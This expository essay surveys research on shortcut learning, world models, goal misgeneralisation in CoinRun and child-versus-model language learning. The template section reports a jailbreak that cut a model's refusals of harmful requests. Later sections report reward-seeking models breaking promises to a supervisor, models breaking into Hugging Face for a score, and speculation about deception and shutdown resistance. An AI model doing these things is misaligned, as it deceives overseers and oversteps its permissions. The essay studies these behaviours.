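We could also treat the original problems as one more set drawn from the same templates. A score of 85 would then be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, which is not very unusual. Most of the 25 models did better on the originals, but their results aren't independent because they all took the same 100 problems. If those were slightly easier than the new versions, every model would score higher on them. The new versions do have somewhat more three-digit answers, although the two models tested on plain addition made almost no mistakes with numbers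 of that size.

Several models also have the same published scores, to the last decimal, as their instruction-tuned versions, which looks like a copying error. But none of these objections could explain a fall in score from 80.7 to 18.0 per cent when problems include an irrelevant clause.

### Grammar as a clue to the subject

A model may also associate a sentence's grammar with its topic. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both fit this template, and a model answered "France" to each.

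To test this under controlled conditions, the researchers further trained OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 facts. Each type of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, always appeared in its own grammatical template. They then asked about the facts using either the usual template or one from another type of fact. The table gives accuracy for the largest version, with 13 billion weights.

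| Wording | Usual template | Another subject's template |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms, which reverse the meaning | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

The model's accuracy fell by more than half when the template came from elsewhere, so it had learned to rely on the link between template and subject. Reversing the meaning made no difference as long as the template was the usual one. But random words with the right parts of speech lowered accuracy to 13 per cent, so grammar alone was not enough. The answer to the nonsense question about Paris is therefore a striking but atypical example.

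The evidence about existing models is weaker. For each example, Shaib and colleagues counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as unfamiliar if it did not. They reworded both kinds with synonyms. GPT-4o then judged the mood of tweets correctly 69 per cent of the time with familiar templates and 36 per cent with unfamiliar ones. A model that did worse with some phrasings than others would show a similar gap even if it had not linked grammar to subject. The researchers call the GPT-4o results speculative, because they do not know whether the model was trained on the relevant dataset, and they tested no reasoning models.

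They also tested whether templates could get a model to comply with harmful requests. OLMo-2 normally refused 40 per cent of 1,000 such requests. When the researchers began each request with an instruction from a reasoning dataset, it refused 2.5 per cent. They attribute this to the instruction's grammar, because that dataset contains no refusals. But when they replaced the words with synonyms and kept the grammar, the refusal rate was 35.7 per cent, so most of the effect came from the particular words. Instructions from a mathematics dataset raised the refusal rate in eight of ten variants.

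### Shortcut, memorised answer or misleading question?

A wrong answer on a modified test can have at least three explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | How to test it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The model had memorised the test | Change names and numbers but keep the steps | Accuracy falls |
| The model learned a shortcut | Make the suspected cue point to a wrong answer | Errors follow the cue |
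| The question is misleading | Give it to careful people | They make the same mistakes |

On HANS, the evidence favours a shortcut. The researchers generated the sentences themselves, the systems' errors followed word overlap, and people's errors did not.

The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o did equally well when names and numbers were changed, so memorised answers cannot explain why it lost 32 points when an irrelevant clause was added. It has plausibly learned a shortcut, "use every number", which usually works because school problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need. The kiwi mistake fits this rule, since small kiwis still count towards the total and their number isn't needed.

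But some of the questions are misleading. In one, someone buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each. The question asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins, "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models removed the donated items first and answered $39. The word "if" makes the donation sound like part of the calculation, so a careful person might also remove those items.

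Another problem asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview answered $261.90, last year's price. This is clearly a mistake, because the question gives today's prices and asks what he should pay today. Testing careful people on the same problems would show how many of the lost points came from ambiguous wording.

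Some of the questions about grammar raise a similar doubt. "Where is Paris undefined?" has no right answer, so a model that replies "France" may be treating the wording as a mistake by the user.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Researchers can avoid most of these uncertainties by training a model from scratch on a small world whose rules they know. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did this with taxi routes through Manhattan. Their street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. No origin-destination pair appeared in both the training and test data, so a model could not pass by memorising whole routes.

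They trained separate models on shortest routes, near-shortest routes (found after randomly altering street lengths), and random walks. Nearly 100 per cent of each model's predicted directions were legal, meaning that a street left the intersection in that direction. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

The researchers then imposed detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. The table shows how often the model still produced a valid route.

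| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A single detour was apparently enough to make the shortest-route model fail in most cases. The model completed 69 per cent of journeys when each turn had a 1 per cent chance of a detour. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, and about 68 per cent of journeys of that length would have no detours (0.99 to the power of 38).

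Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the model trained on them had no examples of how a route continues after one, while the model trained on random walks had many. The random-walk model was also larger and was trained on about 40 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model reads). But the near-shortest model was equally large and was trained on 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-route model, yet it handled detours no better than the shortest-route model did. The variety of the routes therefore seems to matter more than model size or the amount of data, as it did for CLIP.

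### Reconstructing the model's street map

A high rate of legal directions is weak evidence that a model has an accurate map. To show this, Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

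They therefore used a stricter test. When two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both, so a model with an accurate map should accept the same ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 on this test and the random-walk model scored 0.50.

The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They had the model generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, and a program traced each route from its origin. The program kept every intersection in its real place and used real streets wherever they fitted. When the model gave a direction in which no street existed, the program added one, within limits on the length of a street and the number that could meet at an intersection.

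The finished map contained streets that ran east although the model labelled them north-west, and others that would need flyovers to cross existing streets. For comparison, the researchers took correct routes and changed directions at random, as often as the model made mistakes. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent, rather than accurate with a few mistakes in the directions.

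### Losing one's place on a good map

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged this activity over many rides through it. They then compared the activity during new rides with these averages, and could identify the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections. With a similar method, they correctly identified the next intersection along a street in 89 per cent of cases.

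As the hospital experiments showed, a network can contain information that does not affect its answers. Beckmann and colleagues therefore edited the model's internal activity to replace the taxi's current position with a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that led from the new position to the destination. When they inserted random intersections, it chose that move 8 per cent of the time.

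The model evidently had a good map and used it, but it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. If the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may choose a direction that is legal only there. This happened especially when a taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. These cases made up 0.1 per cent of situations in the training distribution, but 5.4 per cent of situations in routes like those used to reconstruct the map.

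Confusing two intersections is often harmless, because the model represents intersections similarly when they have the same legal moves. Serious errors therefore occur mainly under particular conditions, which may be why the model's map looked stranger than one drawn from random errors.

Adding a stronger signal for the correct position during each ride raised the share of fully legal routes from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. On a harder detour test, which usually forced the model to take its least likely legal move, success rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. Vafa and colleagues got similarly odd maps when they chose origins and destinations the same way as in training, so unusually long trips may not be the whole explanation.

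In the models trained on shortest or near-shortest routes, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the position for only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections. Both models had learned the direction of the destination, but little of the street map. Two models can thus fail the same detour test for different reasons, one because it learned a poor map and the other because it lost track of its position on a good one. More varied routes would help in the first case, and training on long, difficult trips might help in the second.

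### Planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on physics. They trained a transformer on simulated planets until it could predict orbits accurately, even in new solar systems. They then trained it further on a small dataset to output the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. Newton's law gives this force as

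F = G·M·m/r²

where M and m are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had used this law to predict orbits should have needed only a few examples to learn the new task. Its predicted forces were poor, and the formulas that best described them made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

The researchers applied the same idea to the board game Othello. They repeatedly trained each model on small datasets in which the label depended only on the board position, then checked which positions it treated alike. The models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, much as the taxi model grouped its intersections.

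In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to how the model received its data. The 2025 experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the model treated neighbouring intervals as no more related than distant ones, so it had to learn from data which points were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not compute a force that depends on r.

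More intervals also require more data. In a simpler test with waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the model's learned spatial map was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of intervals and D the amount of training data. With twice as many intervals, the model would therefore need about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally accurate map.

They gave the model the coordinates as plain numbers, added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up, and limited how many past positions the model could use. With a long history, the model fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. With a very short history, it developed an internal representation of Newtonian forces.

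A short calculation shows why the length of the history matters. For a small time step Δt, the next position is approximately

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

where a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity. The current and previous positions supply everything except the acceleration. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse easily, so the simplest way to predict the next one is to work out the force.

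The planets in the 2025 simulation did not pull on one another, so ellipses correctly described every orbit. As with the cows and camels, two rules, here ellipses and Newton's law, fitted the training data equally well, and inductive bias determined which one the model learned. Liu and colleagues chose a short history because they already knew that the next position depends only on the last two, which a scientist looking for an unknown law would not know. Simulating planets heavy enough to disturb one another's orbits would produce training data that ellipses do not fit.

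## CoinRun: an agent that ran to the wall instead of the coin

Ellipses and Newton's law fitted the planets' orbits equally well. A similar ambiguity can arise when a network learns to act instead of predict. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment, such as a game, and receives a number called a reward after each one. Training adjusts the agent's weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

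Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. A program generates the levels, so the agent has to learn general skills rather than memorise a few routes. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, trained its agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

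During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still skilfully reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

### Two reward rules with identical returns

The agent's training fits two different rules:

R_coin = 10 when the agent first touches the coin, otherwise 0

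R_end = 10 when the agent first reaches the right-hand end, otherwise 0

Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards in a level with later ones counting slightly less:

G = Σₜ γᵗ·rₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number just below 1. Take the end of the level to be the spot where the coin lies in training. An agent that reaches the coin at step T then also reaches the end at step T, so its return is 10γᵀ under both rules. If it dies on the way, its return is 0 under both. The two returns are therefore equal on every training level, whatever the agent does.

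| Level | What the agent does | Reward under R_coin | Reward under R_end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Reaches the end | 10 | 10 |
| Training | Dies on the way | 0 | 0 |
| Test | Runs past the coin to the end | 0 | 10 |
| Test | Takes the coin halfway along | 10 | 0 |

The researchers rewarded only the coin, but training with R_end would have been exactly the same. Inductive bias therefore determined which behaviour the agent learned, and running right was apparently easier to learn than finding a coin, much as the digits were easier to learn than the photographs in the stacked images.

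### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, even though an agent that always ran to the end would still have earned about 98 per cent as much reward in training as an equally skilful one that went for the coin. Moving the coin in a larger share of levels reduced the failure further.

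In the artificial data described earlier, networks memorised the exceptions. An agent that plays a huge variety of levels can't easily do that, which may be why so few exceptions were enough here.

The exceptions also have to be different enough from the rule. In another game, the agent was a mouse in a maze and the reward was a piece of cheese, always in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese around within a region near that corner, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, presumably because this still brought it close to the cheese.

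*CoinRun* describes a fix in which the agent kept training on levels where the coin had moved, without receiving rewards there, and learned to pursue the coin. This still requires access to the new setting before the agent has to work there.

### Running right or running to the wall?

An agent that runs to the wall and one that only runs right also behave the same in ordinary levels. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

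The agent had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward during training. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the agent passed through, while the actor kept moving. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, although they trained together on the same rewards.

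### Failing competently

When a classifier mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel, an observer sees only the wrong label, but an agent acts over many steps, so an observer can see which of its abilities still work. The CoinRun agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it ran to the wall instead of the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. If the agent had got stuck or run into the first enemy, that would have been a failure of capability.

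Langosco and colleagues give a formal test for the difference. Let τ be the path that an agent takes in the new setting. They compare two explanations of it, one being that a goal-directed agent produced it and the other that a "device", a policy with no goal, did:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R)·η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d)·η(d)

Here η(R) is the prior probability of each possible goal R, and η(d) is the prior probability of each device d. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low but p_agent is larger on average than p_device.

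They calculated both quantities in a small grid, where a goal was a square to reach. The test gave a 99.99 per cent probability of goal-directedness to an agent that went to where its target used to be, and 7 per cent to one that got stuck after starting from a new square. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, because it has to cover every goal the agent might have.

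*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It received a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake, so the reward described the task correctly. In training, the agent learned to follow a partner that visited the spheres in the right order. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always went in a wrong order. The agent still followed it and kept receiving negative rewards, even though its past rewards were part of its input.

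When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This hurt its score less, because doing nothing or moving at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, while skilfully following the wrong partner led to a large negative score.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes cases like CoinRun from goal misspecification, where the training objective does not capture what the designers want, as with the program that paused Tetris forever. The CoinRun agent did badly even by the measure used to train it.

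### Language models and their graders

Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models after pretraining. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and an automated grader scores the results. The model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As with the coin and the wall, nobody can tell which it has learned while the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking and develop a way to measure it.

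They made two copies of a model and trained both further on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The measure is

grader gap = share of comprehensions in copy 1 − share of comprehensions in copy 2

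If the first copy used comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model unaffected by either party's preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users' preferences would have a negative gap. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt, because a model may detect that it is being tested and give the answer the testers seem to want.

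They applied this to several stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the grader's gap grew only because later versions learned the documents better, since that should have widened the other gaps too.

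Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could not finish its task without the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other set swaps these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
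|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The gap is more informative than either rate alone. Both sets of documents made the early version break far fewer promises, and Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because the documents drew attention to honesty.

They also checked the measure on models with known habits. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. This version had a gap of 86 points for comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, but Redwood had also judged that it had picked up cheating less strongly.

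These results come from unfinished versions of one model, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning can apparently increase reward-seeking, but it may not do so in every model.

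### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They aim to measure the training pressures behind these changes so that researchers can test arguments that are now mostly qualitative. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

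This could happen because of how many chances each strategy gets to earn reward. If a model makes 10,000 training attempts at one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task has 10,000 chances, and so does the general strategy of working out what the grader checks. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specialised trick has only 100 chances, but the general strategy still has 10,000.

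In the toy model, reward-seeking could dominate after training even if it was rare at the start, provided the training was varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking could be offset by multiplying the variety of training by a roughly constant factor.

But variety should favour any habit that works everywhere, such as reading the instructions carefully or checking one's arithmetic. This advantage applies to broad strategies in general, so it does not show that reward-seeking will beat the others.

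### From game agents to dangerous goals

Langosco and colleagues warn that a highly capable system with the wrong goal might seek power, deceive its operators or stop them from shutting it down. Their warning holds only if the rewards used in training fit more than one goal and the system learns an unintended one. This must also happen in systems that know far more than a game agent, even when their training is more varied, and competent pursuit of the goal must do serious harm.

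Rewards do not fully determine which goal an agent learns. In CoinRun, both rules above fit the training rewards, and the same ambiguity can arise in other systems because no training run covers every situation a system might face.

Agents do sometimes learn an unintended goal, but most of these games were designed to make that likely, with a substitute that matched the intended goal perfectly during training. Agents can also learn a substitute that matches imperfectly. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so collecting keys was nearly always useful. When tested with keys twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, including those it had no use for.

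Critics can reasonably object that small game agents have little prior knowledge. The CoinRun agent had no way to know that people value coins more than walls, while a language model has read a great deal about what people want, so it may learn the intended goal more easily. The research group Geodesic stresses that the effects of reinforcement learning depend on what a model learned in earlier training, and its toy model has "rich-get-richer dynamics". Reinforcement learning might therefore strengthen good habits that a model already has.

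Some evidence supports this. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in an open model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model improved in subjects outside its training and on several alignment benchmarks, though results with other models were much weaker.

But prior knowledge does not remove the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten examples in which it asked for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an arithmetic expression. It coped with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", although it surely had the knowledge to answer. The late version of o3 sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that the grader would reward something other than what the developers wanted, and pursued the reward anyway. This kind of reward-seeking requires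 knowledge of graders, which the CoinRun agent lacked. More knowledge may thus rule out crude substitutes for the intended goal while making subtler ones possible.

Moving the coins during training worked, which is a good objection to any claim that goal misgeneralisation is inevitable. Variety also helped in another game from Shah, Varma and colleagues, where agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields after all the monsters had gone. Agents trained on longer episodes saw the monsters disappear and learned to collect apples instead.

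This repair may not work for reward-seeking. Moving the coin reduces the reward of an agent that runs to the right. But a model that correctly predicts the grader and does what it rewards never gets less reward on a training task than one that does what the developers want. Both get the same reward if the grader is right, and the reward-seeker gets more if the grader is wrong. A reward-seeker that guesses wrongly about the grader does lose reward, but it may only learn to guess better. The same doubt applies to the results on beneficial traits, because a reward-seeker that recognised a benchmark could also score well on it.

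The link to serious harm is the least supported part of the argument. A CoinRun agent at the end of a level is harmless, and a reward-seeker has reason to behave well while it expects a competent grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, argues that a model that could cheat on a programming test but refrains because it expects to be caught would misbehave once it expected no grader or a flawed one. He cites an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a high score, although training had presumably never rewarded a break-in. The incident is evidence that reward-seeking can lead to harmful actions in new settings, but it was far less serious than an attempt to take control from people.

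Greater ability could make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them. If the scoring is wrong, better predictions make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. The danger depends on what that goal is. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives besides reward-seeking would do well in training and carry different risks. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how such motives might lead to human disempowerment, but calls its analysis "inherently speculative". Neither the game experiments nor the measurements on o3 test these routes to disempowerment.

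## Learning words: children compared with language models

Language models train on far more text than anyone could read. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls the difference "close to a million fold".

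| Training tokens | Divided by 200 million |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

The ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion tokens, towards the top of his range. English text has about 1.3 tokens per word, so ratios in words would be about a quarter lower. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) compares 10 to 100 million words for a young child with 1 to 10 trillion for many large models, a ratio of between 10,000 and a million.

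These ratios don't measure sample efficiency, because the two learners end up with different skills. A leading model has learned dozens of languages and a good deal of law, medicine and programming, while a person has learned one or two languages and far fewer facts. It would be fairer to track the same skill in both learners, or to train a model on only as many words as a child hears.

### Vocabulary growth in children and in GPT-2

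Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, studied one skill, learning common words. His data came from a standard checklist on which parents mark the words their child says. The data covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, each with at least three checklists. Three of the five datasets were in American English, one in Norwegian and one in Japanese.

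Frank's model treats each word as a bucket that fills a drop at a time as the child hears the word. The probability P that a child says a word depends on the child's ability θ and the word's difficulty δ:

P = exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ))

Ability grows with age:

θ = ξ + κ·log(t/18) + log(H)

Here t is the child's age in months, ξ is the child's basic learning efficiency and H is the number of waking hours in a month. The exponent κ measures acceleration. The two formulas imply that the odds of saying a word, P/(1 − P), are proportional to t^κ.

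If κ is 1, the odds grow in proportion to age, and therefore to the amount of speech heard if the child hears it at a steady rate. If κ is above 1, the child learns more from a month of listening at age two than from a month at age one. The table is for a word that a child has a 10 per cent chance of saying at 18 months.

| Age | Chance if κ = 1 | Chance if κ = 10.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 10% | 10% |
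| 24 months | 13% | 70% |
| 36 months | 18% | 99% |

Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. He also used transcripts to estimate how often children had heard each word by the age at which half of them say it. This number was much lower for words learned at later ages. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

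For comparison, Frank trained 180 small language models with the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. He used 18 datasets of increasing size, with up to 24 million words of recorded conversation with children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. He then measured how well the models predicted each word in context. The models' exponents were around 1, while the same method gave high exponents for the children's data. Each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the models' remaining avoidable error, regardless of how much data they had already seen. For children, this share rose with age.

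Frank suggests that learning accelerates because children's memory and processing speed improve as they mature, and because they use the language they know to work out new words. He doubts that simple changes in what children hear are responsible, because parents do not usually match their speech closely to the child's level.

However, the exponent measures how steeply the odds rise with age, and a sharp threshold would also make them rise steeply. If a child needed exactly 1,000 exposures to a word and heard it at a steady rate, the odds would jump from zero to certainty in a day without any acceleration. The falling number of exposures is therefore important evidence, because a single fixed threshold for all words would not produce it.

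Parents' reports are also limited because they cover the words a child says, which depend on general speaking ability as well as vocabulary. A child who already understands many words and then starts to speak more clearly would seem to have learned them all at once. Frank wants to link the model to direct measures of vocabulary next.

The result also concerns learning through training, not in-context learning. Frank points out, though, that in-context learning typically appears only after a model has trained on far more data than a child receives.

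### Training on 10 or 100 million words

In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers aim to close the gap in data efficiency between people and machines (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one point of grammar, as in "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and the model is right if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best entries through 2025. The highest scores came from GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words.

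| Learner | Correct on BLiMP |
|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, 100 million words | 86% |
| Individual people | About 90% |
| People's answers combined | 96% |

A model can therefore learn most of this grammar from about as many words as a child hears. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who helped organise the first challenge, drew a similar conclusion, but added that the models do not yet learn in psychologically plausible ways.

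One reason is repetition. In the 2024 challenge, entries that used more computation tended to score higher, and some passed over their text hundreds of times. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, call this implausible as a model of childhood. Since 2025 the rules have allowed about ten passes, which still lets a model process a billion words in the larger category. Bazin and colleagues object that a child hears each sentence only once. The organisers had earlier defended repetition by arguing that people can keep learning from memories of what they heard. The size of the gap depends on how one counts repeats, as with the photographs and glances compared earlier.

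Under the ten-pass limit, the GPT-BERT entries that read text from left to right scored 72 per cent on BLiMP with 10 million words and 79 per cent with 100 million. These scores are lower than those in the table, though reading from left to right may account for part of the drop. Models that can use the words on both sides of a gap usually do better on these tests, and they won all three categories in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), which had 18 teams in its final stage. A child listening to speech cannot use the words that come next.

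Attempts to make training more like childhood have mostly not helped. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did no better on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Ordering the text from simple to complex did not consistently improve results. According to Choshen and colleagues, no entry that added pictures beat the organisers' baselines, and no entry that learned by interacting with another model beat the best text-only entries. The difference between children and these models may therefore come more from how they learn than from which words they receive.

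The tests also cover only part of what children learn. Feng and colleagues trained models on speech recorded by cameras that young children wore at home. Models trained on a single family's recordings, which averaged 142,000 tokens, chose the grammatical sentence 55 per cent of the time on a simple test. Training on all 20 families' recordings, 2.8 million tokens in total, raised this to 67 per cent. On a test of everyday knowledge of the world, both results were about 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

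### Rules that children rarely hear demonstrated

English speakers turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into the question "Will the man who did read the book leave?" by moving "will", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A simpler rule would move the first auxiliary, "did", and produce an ungrammatical question. In a short sentence such as "The man will leave", both rules give the same question.

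By one earlier count, fewer than one in a thousand sentences spoken to children show which rule is right, yet children apply the correct one by about age four and a half. As in the easier version of the cow and camel task, nearly all the data fit both rules, and inductive bias determines which one the learner picks. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued from such cases that children must be born with biases specific to language, which is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

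*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument with models trained on child-like text. Ten million words is a low estimate of what a child has heard by age five, and 50 million a high one. One version of the training text left out the sentences that directly show which rule is right. The table gives the results for transformers, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

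| Rule | 10 million words, direct examples removed | 10 million words, natural mix | 100 million words, natural mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming yes-or-no questions | 56% | 55% | 52% |
| Which noun "herself" refers to | 53% | 53% | 73% |
| Which parts of a sentence a question word can come from | 68% | 68% | 82% |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 78% | 65% | 92% |

Even without direct examples, the models did better than chance on all four rules, though only barely on two. Adding the examples back did not consistently help. More data helped with three of the rules, but not with yes-or-no questions. The 100-million-word text contained a larger share of written material, so the last column does not show the effect of quantity alone. GPT-5.4, a much larger model trained on far more text, scored above 90 per cent on every part of the test.

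Yang and colleagues then tried to give models better inductive biases. They trained some on an artificial language of nested brackets before English, tied the attention of others to each sentence's grammatical structure, and gave nearby words more weight in others early in training. These changes improved the models' general grammar but did not consistently help with the four rules.

The researchers conclude that inborn grammar is not the only possible way to acquire such rules, but that learning as efficiently as a child requires biases they have not found. Bazin and colleagues stress that the models do not refute Chomsky's argument, because the models perform poorly on the constructions it concerns. They add that this failure does not prove him right. Both points seem fair. A different general-purpose learner might succeed where these models failed, and a child's test results cannot be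 compared directly with a model's probabilities.

### Evolution as earlier training

A common objection to all these comparisons is that a child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a language model starts from random weights. On this view, evolution is the equivalent of pretraining, and childhood is only the last and shortest phase of learning.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of such pretraining. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is actually even smaller, at 0.75 gigabytes, because it has 3 billion base pairs of two bits each. Patel thinks evolution instead found good settings for learning and good loss functions, and that the brain's connections develop mainly during a person's life.

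This is a good argument against the idea that babies inherit something like a trained network. But useful inductive biases can take up very little space. In the experiments on planetary orbits, limiting how many past positions a network was given was enough to change the law it learned. Evolution may have found many such biases, which would partly explain why people learn from less data.

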